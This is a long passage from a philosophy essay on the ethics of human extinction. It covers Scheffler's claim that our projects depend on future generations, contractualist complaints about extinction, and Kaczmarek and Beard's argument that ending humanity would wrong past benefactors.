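Scheffler's most surprising claim is that in some respects the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own. We all know that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it and most people don't lose interest in their work. The infertile world differs from ours only in that no new people will replace us, but we would regard it as a catastrophe. So the absence of people we have never met would undermine our lives more than our own deaths do, or even the deaths of everyone we love.

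Scheffler considers two simpler explanations. One is that the last generation would have no one to look after them in old age. He agrees that this would be frightening, but doubts that people would be calm about the end of humanity even if reliable robots could care for them.

The other explanation is that we have always known we will die, whereas people in the infertile world have had a shock. Scheffler accepts that the shock would make things worse. He says we would also react badly if we had grown up believing we were immortal and found out the truth in middle age. But he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any better off. He expects they would never have had much confidence in their activities.

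This is the weakest point in the comparison. We have had our whole lives to get used to dying, and we choose projects that our deaths won't spoil, often because other people can carry them on. People who had always known that no one would follow them might also choose differently, putting more into music and friendship and less into institutions. Scheffler may be right that they would still be unhappy, but his only evidence is that it seems plausible. Hiller argues that this reasoning is fallacious.

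Even if the comparison works, it shows less than it may seem to. We need oxygen to value anything, but we don't conclude that oxygen matters more to us than our lives. Scheffler considers a similar example, a mineral in our diet, and replies that humanity's survival is different in two ways. It matters to us for its own sake, and its loss would strike us as a *reason* to care less about other things, whereas a mineral deficiency would only cause us to care less. That seems right, but he claims only that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on humanity's survival than on our own. He doesn't claim that we would generally do more to protect humanity than to protect ourselves.

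Scheffler does think we would do more in some cases. Suppose you can either die sooner while humanity goes on, or live longer as the only person on Earth because everyone else has died. Scheffler would choose without hesitation to die sooner. But he would also rather die with everyone else than live on alone, so his choice may only show that he couldn't bear a life without other people. Kolodny suggested a better test, which Scheffler gives in a footnote. You can either die sooner while humanity survives, or live to old age and have humanity die out when you do. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner isn't doing it to avoid loneliness. Scheffler doesn't say what he would choose in this case.

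Frankfurt doubted that our wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies. *Death and the Afterlife* quotes Frankfurt's suggestion that the wish may amount to little more than the fact that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires". Scheffler's lectures contain an answer to each point. He says it would be misleading to treat his choice as a sign of hidden altruism, because it mostly reveals how much our own lives depend on other people. When discussing the wish to have descendants, he also says that explaining a desire by evolution doesn't show that it isn't real, any more than explaining parental love by evolution shows that it isn't love.

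Kolodny's printed reply is mainly about Scheffler's third lecture, on whether it makes sense to fear death. Scheffler holds that living forever would undermine our values just as the end of humanity would, but that we can still reasonably fear dying. He called this position "strange and unsettling". *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a set of reading notes on the reply, reports Kolodny's difficulty with it, which is that if an endless life would have nothing of value in it for us, we can't fear death simply because it deprives us of more good things. This difficulty doesn't affect Scheffler's case that we depend on later generations, which is just as strong if living forever would be wonderful.

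### If humanity will end anyway

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do. If dying out soon would make our activities pointless, why wouldn't dying out later do the same?

Scheffler discusses this problem through a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. A doctor tells him this won't happen for billions of years. We laugh at Alvy, but on Scheffler's view he might have a point if the end were due shortly after his own death. Scheffler takes it as a fact about us that we don't need humanity to be immortal, only to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die. He isn't sure that we have a reason for this. He guesses that we can't really grasp billions of years, so we don't know how to fit humanity's distant end into our thinking about what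 matters.

That may well explain why we stay calm, but it doesn't show that we are right to. If only a failure of imagination keeps us from despair, perhaps we ought to despair now. Wolf draws the opposite conclusion from the same scene. Alvy has plenty of time and good reason to do useful homework, and she thinks this would still be true if humanity had only a short time left.

The timing of extinction matters to long-term projects because their benefits take time to reach people, which is a better explanation than Scheffler's. A cure for cancer discovered in fifty years would save an enormous number of lives even if humanity died out a million years later, but hardly any if humanity died out the following month. This explanation doesn't apply to activities whose rewards are immediate, like listening to music. For them, extinction next century seems no more relevant than extinction in a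 billion years, which is another reason to side with Wolf about them.

In a Boston Review essay on Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares the dependence of each generation on the next to a Ponzi scheme. To reconstruct the worry, suppose that what one generation does is worthwhile only if what the next generation does is worthwhile too. Then nothing the last generation does is worthwhile, so the same is true of the generation before it, and so on back to us. But this follows only if *everything* worthwhile depends on what comes later, and Scheffler exempts relief from pain. If doctors in the second-to-last generation develop a better painkiller, their work is worthwhile because the last people on Earth will suffer less, even though no one will come after them.

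So the timing objection limits how much of the future Scheffler's argument covers, but doesn't defeat it. A healthy period after our deaths might mean several centuries, or perhaps some thousands of years, but is unlikely to mean the billion years Parfit had in mind. The philosopher Johann Frick has made a related point, that our interest in humanity's survival fades with distance. In a paper Scheffler mentions, James Lenman argues that from an impersonal point of view it makes no difference whether humanity ends sooner or later, though he thinks each generation has good reasons of its own to prefer that it be later.

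### Caring about future generations without a duty to

In a later book, Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, returned to these reasons and set them against the utilitarian approach to the future. In a review of the book, Greaves explains his complaint that utilitarianism makes our reasons to care about future people look as if they were all moral duties, motivated by sympathy. Scheffler describes four other kinds of reason:

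- *Reasons of interest.* The value of many of our own activities depends on humanity surviving long after we die. This is the argument of the lectures.
- *Reasons of love.* We are attached to humanity itself and don't want to lose it.
- *Reasons of valuation.* If we value something, such as music or science, we normally want it to last, and it can last only if there are people to keep it going.
- *Reasons of reciprocity.* Future people need us to leave them a habitable world, and we need them if what we do is to have its full value.

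Scheffler still leaves some room for beneficence, the duty to do good to others. In a 2021 chapter, *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, he says that these other reasons can support our moral motives when we face threats like climate change and nuclear weapons. People often lack the motivation to deal with such threats, and realizing that they have something of their own at stake may help.

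In the book, Scheffler says we want "the causal and temporal chain of generations" to continue. Crocker (2021) doubts that the causal part matters so much, arguing that we would care about future people for Scheffler's reasons even if they were connected to us in some very unfamiliar way. The title of Shiffrin's reply to the lectures, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", raises the related question of whether we want our own values to last or only want there to be someone who values things. Scheffler had considered a case like this in a footnote, where a new intelligent species appears on Earth just as humans die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, especially if they shared our values, but that most of us wouldn't find it as good as humanity's survival. He also says we want humanity to survive even though we know our descendants' values will change, in some ways that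 we wouldn't welcome.

All four kinds of reason depend on what people already care about, so they are stronger for some people than for others. A young scientist who has just started a forty-year research programme has a much larger stake in the next few centuries than a man who cares only about his own comfort. James's novel has characters like this man, whose egotism protects them from the general despair, and it is hard to see how Scheffler could persuade them that they would lose much if humanity ended after they died.

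## Whether lost projects make an extinction death worse than another death

Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to survive are reasons that living people have, so a contractualist can take them into account, unlike the total of future happiness. But wanting humanity to survive is not itself a complaint, and anyone who dies in an extinction already has a complaint about dying. The afterlife conjecture (Scheffler's prediction that people would lose faith in much of what they do if no one were to follow them) adds to this complaint only if the loss of later generations gives the living something to object to beyond their own deaths.

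### The complaints that Finneron-Burns accepts

Finneron-Burns allows existing people two kinds of complaint about extinction. One is about pain and early death. Philosophers have argued since Epicurus about whether death is bad for the person who dies, because she no longer exists to suffer from it. Finneron-Burns leaves that question open. She argues that causing someone to die early can fail to respect her as a rational being, and that this gives her a reason to reject a principle permitting it, whether or not death reduces her well-being. An early death gives no grounds for complaint if nobody wronged the person, as when she dies of a cancer that nobody could have prevented or treated.

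A murder victim has this complaint too, and it doesn't depend on how many other people die or on what happens afterwards.

The other kind is about psychological harm. People who hoped for children would learn that they will never have any, and people who expected others to carry on their work would learn that no one will. *After the Meteor Strike*, a review of Scheffler's book in the London Review of Books, describes the effect he predicts as "a general draining of meaning from our lives". If he is right, the harm is serious, and for a young person it could last sixty years.

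Travis Timmerman's paper *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* describes the lost hopes more fully. People who want children may turn down jobs, save money and choose where to live and whom to marry with children in mind. If everyone became infertile, they would have made these sacrifices for nothing. Teachers, paediatricians and youth sports coaches would also lose a future they had counted on, even if they never wanted children.

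Timmerman argues that people can have reason to lament a loss that leaves them no worse off overall. He imagines a family who spend years preparing for a trip to the Louvre, including taking art history classes to get more out of it. The museum burns down the night before their visit. They go on bike tours and visit palaces instead, and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. They still have reason to lament the loss of the paintings and their wasted preparation.

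A contractualist can use this example. If an arsonist started the fire, the family could object to what he did to their plans, and he couldn't answer by pointing out how much they enjoyed the bicycles. But their objection would be much weaker than if he had ruined their holiday. The same is true of infertility. The better people are at finding other things to live for, the weaker their complaint, though they may still have one.

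### From depending on later people to having a complaint

Finneron-Burns's second ground is about how people would feel. Scheffler's view suggests a complaint that doesn't depend on feelings, because he thinks some of our activities really would lose their value.

1. Some of what I do is worthwhile only if other people live for some time after me.
2. If humanity ends too soon, what I have done is worth less.
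3. My life then goes less well for me.
4. So a principle that permits people to end humanity burdens me.
5. A principle that forbids it wouldn't burden anyone as much.
6. So I can reasonably reject the principle that permits it.

Scheffler argues for the first two steps. The third is harder to defend than it looks. Timmerman distinguishes two claims that might support it. He thinks few people would deny the first, that how meaningful a project is depends partly on how much it benefits anyone. The second, that having meaningful projects makes a person better off, is controversial, and he takes no position on it. If the second claim is false, a cancer researcher's work could become less meaningful without making her worse off.

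A contractualist may not need the second claim, because complaints can concern things other than well-being. For example, a person can object to a burden imposed because of her race. It seems reasonable to want your life's work to come to something, whether or not that counts as part of your well-being. I will still speak of what people lose, but the loss need not be a loss of well-being.

The argument also doesn't need everyone to have projects that depend on later people. Scanlon considers what people in a given position typically have reason to want, and many people work partly for those who come after them. Step 5 is more of a problem, because it holds when someone wants to blow up the world but can fail when keeping humanity going would demand a lot of people alive now.

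### Two cancer researchers

In an infertile world where everyone lives out their life, the complaint about lost projects might be one of the main ones. When everyone is killed, it has to add something to each person's complaint about being killed, which is already very strong.

Suppose Ines and Judith are both working on a treatment for the same cancer. Both die painlessly at fifty, but would otherwise have lived to eighty-five. Ines dies in a gas explosion caused by a careless builder. Her colleagues carry on, and thirty years later her results help them find a cure. Judith dies at the same instant as everyone else on Earth, in a catastrophe that somebody caused and nobody else saw coming.

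First, suppose that only a person's own experiences can be good or bad for her. Then Ines and Judith have lost the same thing, since each had fifty years and missed another thirty-five. Ines's work succeeded and Judith's came to nothing, but neither woman ever learns this. So Judith's complaint is no stronger than Ines's.

If Judith instead gets a year's warning, she spends the year frightened, grieving for her children in advance and unable to see the point of going to the lab. This makes her worse off than Ines, but only because she was warned. If her extra complaint depends on the warning, an official who knows about the catastrophe benefits her by keeping quiet, and someone who destroys humanity quickly and without warning leaves every victim with only the ordinary complaint of death.

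This knowledge condition also applies to a subtler loss that Scheffler describes. He thinks we take comfort in the fact that people who know us will outlive us, because it lets us imagine the future as a place where we would still be at home, like "a party one had to leave early". If we knew that no one would be there, the future would seem empty and alien. But Judith doesn't know that no one will outlive her, so she keeps this comfort until she dies. If only experience counts, it is no worse for her that the comfort rests on a mistake.

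Someone who thinks only experience matters to us might say that we mind the prospect of doomsday only because it distresses us. Scheffler replies that we would have nothing to be distressed about unless doomsday itself mattered to us.

Timmerman objects that someone could believe that only experiences are good and still be horrified to learn that humanity is ending, because the world will contain far less good than she expected. This seems right, and it matters more for a contractualist than for Scheffler. The future can matter *to* Judith without its loss being bad *for* her. If she is horrified because other people will miss out on happiness, her reason is impersonal and can't support a complaint.

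### If frustrated aims count

There are good reasons to think that well-being depends on more than experience. A man whose wife and friends secretly despise him seems to have a worse life than he thinks, even if he never finds out. Scanlon himself treats success in one's rational aims as part of well-being. On a view like this, Judith has lost something that Ines hasn't, because she gave half her life to a cure that will never help anyone. Timmerman says that the life such a researcher had already lived would have been much more meaningful if the asteroid had been on course to miss.

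But not everything a person wants can count in this way. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an illness that seems fatal and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears about it, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. For most people, a general wish that humanity should last is probably more like this wish than like Judith's research. If so, the complaint belongs to people who have put their own effort into something that needs successors, and it concerns that effort rather than the loss of humanity's future as such.

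Even then, extinction does no extra damage to some projects. A novelist who dies halfway through her only book leaves it unfinished whether or not anyone else survives. Timmerman describes an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While working, she learns that everyone has become infertile. She may feel that the sculpture is now less worth making, because the tradition of sculpting will die out. Timmerman thinks this would be a mistake, since the same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. He adds that most people choose their jobs and hobbies mainly for the sake of people who are already alive. Suddenly killing everyone could still wreck those projects, because a nurse's patients would die with her, but a flood that destroyed her town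 could do the same.

We can see how much the loss adds for someone like Judith by comparing her with a third researcher, Karin, who lives to eighty-five but spends her career on an approach that turns out to be useless. Although Karin's life has gone less well than she hoped, hardly anyone would say she has lost as much as Ines, who died thirty-five years early but whose work succeeded. So for most people, wasted work is a much smaller loss than an early death.

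Some people would disagree about their own lives. A researcher might gladly die at fifty if that guaranteed the cure, and regard the failure of her work as worse than her death. But contractualists look at what people in a given position typically have reason to want, so one person's unusual devotion probably doesn't determine how strong the complaint is. If frustrated aims count, dying in an extinction is somewhat worse for people like Judith than dying in an accident, but how much worse it would have to be to change our priorities is a separate question.

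Judith may care more about her children than about her research, and they die when she does, while Ines's children grow up. As Scheffler says, we don't want the people we love to die early, whether or not we live to see it. This is probably the biggest difference between the two deaths. But it has little to do with the future of humanity, because a bomb that kills only one family inflicts the same loss on the parents. Counting the children's deaths twice would also be a mistake, since the children have their own complaints and Judith can add only her own stake in their survival.

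Ines's husband grieves for her for decades and can complain about the builder as well, but no one is left to grieve for Judith. Scheffler, discussing why we prefer to die before the people we love, notes that it spares us the pain of losing each of them. A sudden extinction spares everybody that pain. So on an experience-only view, each victim of extinction has a complaint no stronger than Ines's, and no bereaved relatives are left to complain as well.

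### Who can complain in five cases

The table shows which complaints arise from five ways humanity might end. The last column applies only if frustrated aims count. It leaves aside possible people and the dead.

| How humanity ends | Death or bodily interference | Psychological harm | Frustrated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, unforeseen killing | Everyone, for the years they lose | No one | People whose projects needed others to survive |
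| Foreseen killing | Everyone, for the years they lose | Everyone who knows and is frightened, grieves or loses heart | People whose projects needed others to survive |
| Forced sterilisation | Everyone sterilised, for the assault on their bodies; no one dies early | People who wanted children or expected successors | Would-be parents, and people whose projects needed successors |
| Secret, painless sterilisation | Everyone sterilised, for the lack of consent; no one dies early | No one at first; the same people as in forced sterilisation once births stop | Would-be parents, and people whose projects needed successors |
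| Childlessness chosen by all | No one | No one, if everybody stays content with the choice | People may lose such aims, but they have chosen to |

The sterilisation in the fourth case couldn't stay secret. Someone might conceal who sterilised everyone and how, but within a year the maternity wards would be empty, and people would feel much the same shock and despair as after forced sterilisation. But someone who secretly sterilises a woman wrongs her even if she never finds out or would have decided against children, because he takes away a decision that belonged to her.

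If we rely on these complaints, the strength of the objection oddly depends on how humanity ends and not on the length of the future it loses. All five cases in the table end human history, and if they happened at about the same time, humanity would lose about the same future in each. Yet everyone alive has a complaint of death against the killings, the complaints against the sterilisations are weaker, and there seems to be no complaint in the last case.

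### When everyone agrees

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile but so happy that they don't mind having no children. Suppose everyone alive takes it. The drug prevents the kind of despair found in James's novel. If only experience counts, everyone who takes it is better off. If frustrated aims count, Judith loses something when her research stops mattering, even though she no longer cares. But she knew this would happen and thought the drug was worth it, so it is hard to see how she could object to a principle that let her choose.

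Glover thought ending the human race would be about the worst thing anyone could do. But a contractualist who accepts only Finneron-Burns's two grounds can't say that taking the drug is wrong if everyone really agrees to it. In practice, this condition is hard to meet, because a three-year-old can't consent to becoming infertile and might later object to what her parents decided for her. The adults would have to let every child grow up and choose for herself.

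Parfit's case in which everyone chooses a thousand years of life over having children is a harder test, because nobody's mind has to change and many people's projects would do better. Judith could spend three centuries on her cure and then watch it save people for another six. The treatment ends some hopes, including hopes of raising a child, but those who want children more than they want the extra centuries can refuse it, so the complaint about lost projects nearly disappears.

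Parfit expected two groups to see nothing wrong here. Pessimists think that most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to inflict life on anyone. He found this fairly plausible about earlier centuries, but he thought our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. The other group are optimists who think most lives are worth living but accept that an act can't be wrong, or an outcome worse, if it is worse for no one.

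Parfit called these principles "deeply mistaken" because of what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. A contractualist doesn't have to accept either principle, but in this case she seems to agree with the optimists that nobody acts wrongly, because it is hard to find anyone who has been wronged. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard grant that some plausible views imply this about a unanimous decision to end humanity, but argue that we would wrong the people who came before us and made sacrifices for posterity.

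Contractualism may permit extinction by choice even without complete agreement. Suppose almost everyone decides to have no children, with or without a drug, and Judith objects because her research needs future patients. She has a real complaint about a principle that lets them all stay childless. But the alternative principle would require some of them to have children they don't want, and their complaints about that are surely stronger than hers. Step 5 fails here. Contractualists can condemn someone who sterilises the world by force, but if humanity dies out because people exercise their own right to stay childless, the disappointed minority probably can't reject the principle that allows it.

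### An interest that fades

Frick objects to relying on our own interest in posterity, because that interest is weaker for generations further in the future. Most people care a great deal about how their grandchildren will live, and an author may hope to have readers in a hundred years. But very few people have a project that would suffer if humanity died out in the year 12,000. It would still seem terrible for humanity to end then, and our interest in our projects can hardly explain why.

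Frick's point doesn't weaken the complaint against an extinction that happens soon. If humanity dies out within the next few decades, that will happen when our interest in its survival is strongest. Cancer researchers won't have found cures, and parents will see their children grow up childless or won't see them grow up at all. People alive now would have about as strong a complaint of this sort as anyone could.

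People alive in the year 11,900 will also have projects, and an extinction in 12,000 will be near for them. If contractualists can solve the non-identity problem, the victims of a bomb buried today could complain about their unfinished work as well as their deaths. So whenever humanity ends by violence, some people will have both complaints, but the reason we have on our own behalf to prevent extinction weakens the further away it is.

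The objection is stronger against the idea that these complaints could reflect the size of humanity's future. Suppose we learned that something unstoppable would wipe out humanity in the year 3000, and then someone threatened to wipe it out next week. Judith's complaint would be almost exactly as strong as if humanity had a billion years left, because her cure could still help people for nearly a thousand years, and her work doesn't need more than that to have been worthwhile. But humanity would lose only about a thousand years in the first case, compared with about a billion in the second.

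The complaint also doesn't support Parfit's view that the step from the 99% war to extinction is bigger than the step from peace to that war. A war that killed 99% of people would end most cancer research, close the orchestras and destroy a great many traditions. The survivors might restart some of these after a few centuries, which would be some consolation to a researcher whose papers survived until then. But for most people, the 99% war would already do a large part of the damage to their projects. Counting frustrated aims therefore makes both steps worse, and may well add more to the first.

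Beard and Kaczmarek say that on the views of Finneron-Burns and Frick, causing extinction is in at least one way less wrong than many people have thought, because preventing happy lives isn't part of what makes it wrong. Counting frustrated aims doesn't change this, because they are a different loss, suffered by people who already exist.

Timmerman imagines that we have overwhelming evidence that intelligent life will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and flourish there for hundreds of millions of years, but then learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before this happens. Timmerman thinks it would be wrong to be indifferent, because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. If we should still be sorry, it can't be because someone has a complaint, since no one on Earth has lost a project or the hope of a child, and no one will ever exist on the planet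 to miss anything.

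## Whether the dead are wronged when humanity ends

If everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out, the dead might still have a complaint. Finneron-Burns suggests in her 2017 paper that past people could object to a principle that lets us abandon their projects. A mason who spent thirty years on the lower walls of a cathedral, for example, had reason to want later masons to finish it. But she doubts that such a complaint could outweigh living people's control over their own bodies, some of which they would lose if they were required to have children to continue past people's projects.

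She is surely right if the dead can appeal only to their projects. No one has to become a violin maker because her great-grandfather hoped the family workshop would last. In their 2020 paper on obligations to the past, Kaczmarek and Beard rely on the weightier fact that past people made sacrifices so that others could have better lives.

### A wasted liver

They call their main example Liver Transplant. Jeff is very sick through no fault of his own and needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger with no obligation to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation.

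Most people will think that Jeff has treated Michael badly by drinking, even though Michael loses ten years of life whether Jeff dies within months or lives soberly to ninety. Kaczmarek and Beard explain this reaction by saying that what a beneficiary does later can make a sacrifice more or less morally worthwhile. Giving up ten years of life is a terrible sacrifice if it gives Jeff four months, but a reasonable one if it gives him forty years.

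They generalize from the case to what they call the Unfinished Business Account. On this account, a beneficiary wrongs a benefactor if:

- the benefactor went beyond her duty, at great cost to herself;
- she reasonably judged that this would let the beneficiary achieve a good greater than what she gave up;
- the beneficiary fails to promote the good she made possible.

The argument about extinction then runs as follows.

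1. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and did more than duty required.
2. How worthwhile their sacrifices were depends partly on what later people do with the benefits.
3. If we cause human extinction, we cut those benefits short and make the sacrifices less worthwhile.
4. So we wrong the people who made them.

A unanimous vote for extinction doesn't help, because the living can't waive a claim that belongs to someone else.

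The condition about going beyond duty excludes more people than it may seem to. A volunteer who dies resisting an invasion has a complaint if we squander the peace he won. A conscript who dies next to him loses just as much but may have no complaint, because he had no choice. The same is true of enslaved people whose labour built cities we still live in. They have a much more serious grievance against their enslavers, but it would be odd if the end of humanity wronged only those who suffered voluntarily.

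### Wronging people who no longer exist

One might object that nothing we do now can wrong a person who died in 1944. Someone who thinks frustrated aims make a life go worse could reply that we harm the dead by undoing what they worked for. The Unfinished Business Account doesn't depend on that reply, because one person can wrong another without making him worse off, as Jeff wrongs Michael.

The legal philosopher Carl Wellman's idea of surviving duties shows how this can be true even of the dead. Wellman held that dead people have no rights, but that a duty can outlast the person whose right created it. Suppose you promise a dying friend to look after her dog, then abandon it after her funeral. You have wronged her as well as the dog, because your promise gave her a right while she was alive, and her death didn't release you from the duty it created. Meyer (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice*,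 applies the idea to the dead victims of past wrongs, and treats symbolic compensation as a way for the living to fulfil a surviving duty towards them.

Your friend's case is easier than that of our distant forebears because you made her a promise, and we made none to anyone who died before we were born. Where there was no promise, a contractualist can consider Michael before the operation, while he is deciding whether to give up ten years of his life. Anyone in his position has reason to want a principle that forbids recipients to squander such gifts, and in most cases the principle would be only a small burden on recipients. Michael has this reason while he is alive, and it doesn't depend on whether the recipient is Jeff or someone born a century later.

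The dead are much better placed to complain than people who would never be born. Michael exists whatever Jeff does, and he pays for the gift either way. Scanlon also includes those who have existed among the people we can wrong.

### Luck, foresight and agreement

A sacrifice can also come to nothing by accident. Suppose Jeff stays sober but a bus kills him four months after the operation. The transplant has achieved just as little, yet Jeff hasn't wronged Michael. This fits the Unfinished Business Account, on which Jeff wrongs Michael only by failing to promote the good, not by being unlucky. If an asteroid that nobody could stop destroyed humanity, our forebears' sacrifices would be less worthwhile, but no one would have wronged them. People who caused the extinction, or who could easily have prevented it and didn't bother, wouldn't have the excuse of bad luck.

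It is harder to say what we owe to people who never thought about the far future. A woman who died carrying grain into a besieged town was probably thinking of her neighbours and their children. In their 2022 reply to Finneron-Burns, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard say that benefactors expect the people they help to respond to moral reasons, not to the benefactors' wishes and hopes. If so, the woman's complaint about humanity's end might include the loss of a vaccine that the townspeople's descendants would have invented six centuries later, even though she had never heard of vaccines.

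That is plausible up to a point. If Jeff used his extra years to write a symphony, Michael's gift would be more worthwhile, even if neither had expected the symphony. But the formula in the 2020 paper refers to a good that the benefactor *reasonably judged* she was making possible. If she judged that the grain would save the town, and the town survived and prospered for six hundred years, it is hard to see what business she left unfinished.

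We also didn't agree to any of this. If a stranger washes your windows while you are out, he can't demand payment when you come home. Jeff at least accepted the liver, whereas nobody could refuse the benefits of smallpox eradication before being born. Finneron-Burns supports this point with a case in which I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. She says they haven't betrayed my trust, because trust requires a prior agreement.

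Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours do betray my trust, but with adequate justification. I was counting on them to act rightly, which here meant doing as much good with the money as they could. I could count on that without any agreement. But giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice for them, and perhaps more than I can ask.

This reply makes trust almost irrelevant. If trusting people just means expecting them to do as they ought, it can't explain why they ought to set up the college fund. Kaczmarek and Beard more or less accept this, since they say the wrong is in disregarding the reasons that come from the sacrifice, and they allow that "trust" may not be the right word. Their argument therefore depends heavily on our reaction to Liver Transplant, which may come partly from the fact that Jeff accepted the liver knowing what it was for. If surgeons had given it to him while he was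 unconscious, his drinking would still seem disrespectful to Michael, but less so.

The two sides are closer on bodily integrity than they first appear. In their original paper, Kaczmarek and Beard set two limits on what the dead can require. The first is that benefactors can't oblige anyone to make a greater sacrifice than their own. The second is that obligations to the past should broadly fit our long-term interests and our conception of a good life if they are to decide what we should do. The first limit might not protect a woman who doesn't want children, since a pregnancy is usually a smaller sacrifice than a soldier's death, but the second does if raising a child has no place in the life she wants. So the dead probably can't require unwilling people to have children, as Finneron-Burns suspected.

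### When a sacrifice has paid off

Finneron-Burns returned to the argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). One of her two main criticisms is that the argument is ambiguous about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, which affects how persuasive it is and how well it can be defended against objections.

Suppose Jeff stays sober for thirty years and only then starts drinking. If realising the benefits means getting enough out of the liver to justify what Michael gave up, Jeff has done so. If it means getting everything he could, he hasn't, but then hardly any beneficiary does. People have already benefited for centuries from many of the sacrifices our forebears made, so on the first reading we may owe most of them nothing more.

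Kaczmarek and Beard reply that they never meant to draw a line between worthwhile and worthless sacrifices. A sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, however worthwhile it already is, and there is always some reason to make it so. Whether this reason amounts to an obligation depends on at least three things:

- how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help;
- how much helping would cost us;
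- how well the obligation fits our disposition to bear such burdens even when we don't have to.

This resolves the ambiguity, but the last item on the list creates a problem. People who unanimously decide to end humanity are presumably not very disposed to bear burdens for its sake, so their obligation to the dead is weaker than ours. Yet Kaczmarek and Beard wanted the obligation for this very case. A person's lack of inclination to honour his benefactors shouldn't reduce what he owes them.

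Kaczmarek and Beard themselves now think the formula may cover too few cases. Suppose Michael gives up ten years so that Jeff, who has another incurable disease, can live for one more year. Michael knows he is giving up more than Jeff can gain, so he hasn't made a greater good possible. But if Jeff wastes the year drinking, he seems to wrong Michael at least a little. They suggest replacing "a greater" good with "some" good, though they say this may lead to other complications. The formula would then cover many more of the dead, including people who gave up a great deal for very little.

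### Whether the gift extends to people not yet born

Finneron-Burns also criticizes the argument for relying on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits, the benefits that people supposedly receive by coming into existence with good lives. Jeff's extra years would have been good for Jeff. If humanity's extra centuries would be good for someone in the same way, the obvious candidates are the people who would live in them.

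Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they make this assumption, but deny that it begs the question against philosophers who think an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone. Those philosophers reject the claim that we wrong possible people by failing to create them. The argument from past sacrifices doesn't use that claim, because the complaint belongs entirely to the person who made the sacrifice. The argument requires only that good lives would be good for the people who live them, so that their absence makes a sacrifice less worthwhile.

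Kaczmarek and Beard also point to the gratitude people feel towards Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped prevent nuclear launches during Cold War false alarms by disobeying military orders. Many of us would never have been born if a nuclear war had broken out, so we can't say that these men made us better off than we would otherwise have been. Kaczmarek and Beard think we are still right to be grateful, and that the best explanation is that what the men did was good for us.

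Even if we grant all of this, we can still doubt that the argument applies to extinction. Suppose Jeff never touches alcohol and lives to ninety, but has no children. On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, Michael's gift would have been more worthwhile if Jeff had become a father, because it would have made several more good lives possible. So Jeff fails to promote a good that the gift made possible. Kaczmarek and Beard can say that he is justified, as the neighbours were in buying their kitchen, but hardly anyone would think he had done anything to Michael that needed justifying.

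Kaczmarek and Beard might answer that Michael gave his liver to one man, whereas our forebears made sacrifices for posterity in general. A closer case would be a woman who ruins her health planting an orchard for whoever may live in her village after her. The next generation would wrong her if they cut down the trees for fun while their children went hungry. If the last villagers grow old without having had children and the apples rot on the ground, that is sad, but it is much less clear that they have wronged her, since she wanted the people who lived there to have apples and they all did.

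### Progress without a complainant

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, uses the same phrase for a different idea, which comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but thought it would be a shame if humanity ended with some of its long-term endeavours incomplete. Knutzen sets aside appeals to gratitude and past sacrifice, of which he is quite sceptical, and asks what would be lost if we stopped partway through.

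Knutzen's answer depends on a distinction between activities that have a goal and activities that don't. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can bring that goal closer. Art, he assumes for the sake of illustration, has no such goal, though it can be good to keep making it. Extinction would end both, but it would leave a valuable task unfinished only in science. Here Knutzen also departs from Scheffler, whose view gives people reason to preserve what they value but no reason, as such, to want it to develop.

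Knutzen argues that finishing such tasks matters apart from anyone's welfare. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural progress, or last a shorter time and reach its full potential. People would be equally well off on average in both futures, so the longer one would contain more total welfare. Many of us would still see something in favour of the shorter future, and he thinks this is because it would be more meaningful.

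Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. If the team wins, the runners who died long before the finish share in the victory. He doesn't claim that the last runner would wrong everyone who ran before her if she stopped running, though the comparison might suggest it. He also warns against putting much weight on personal contributions, since it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's achievements mainly because of our own small part in them. He thinks it would be good for future people to understand nature, whoever they are and whoever came before them.

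The value Knutzen describes is impersonal, as he says himself, so it can't support a complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard do identify people who could complain, namely the dead, but they need to show that childless successors wrong them. Knutzen doesn't need to show this, because he doesn't claim that anyone is wronged. His view also has a limit that theirs lacks. If humanity one day completed all its worthwhile tasks, extinction would no longer be bad in the way he has in mind, even if people could go on living happily for another billion years. He accepts this because he is offering only one of several reasons why extinction would be bad.

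He also denies that what we owe to the victims of history is a reason to keep humanity going. We have reason to remember past injustice and make amends for it, but he thinks this gives us no reason to ensure that someone will always be around to remember it. Someone who agrees with him about victims may ask why benefactors are different. A duty to use a gift well, like a duty to make amends, may apply to whoever is around without requiring that anyone be around.

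### The dead against the living

Even if Kaczmarek and Beard are right that extinction wrongs the dead, we still need to know how much this complaint weighs. They mention two tests from the philosopher Frances Kamm: how much a duty can require a person to sacrifice, and which duty takes priority when two conflict.

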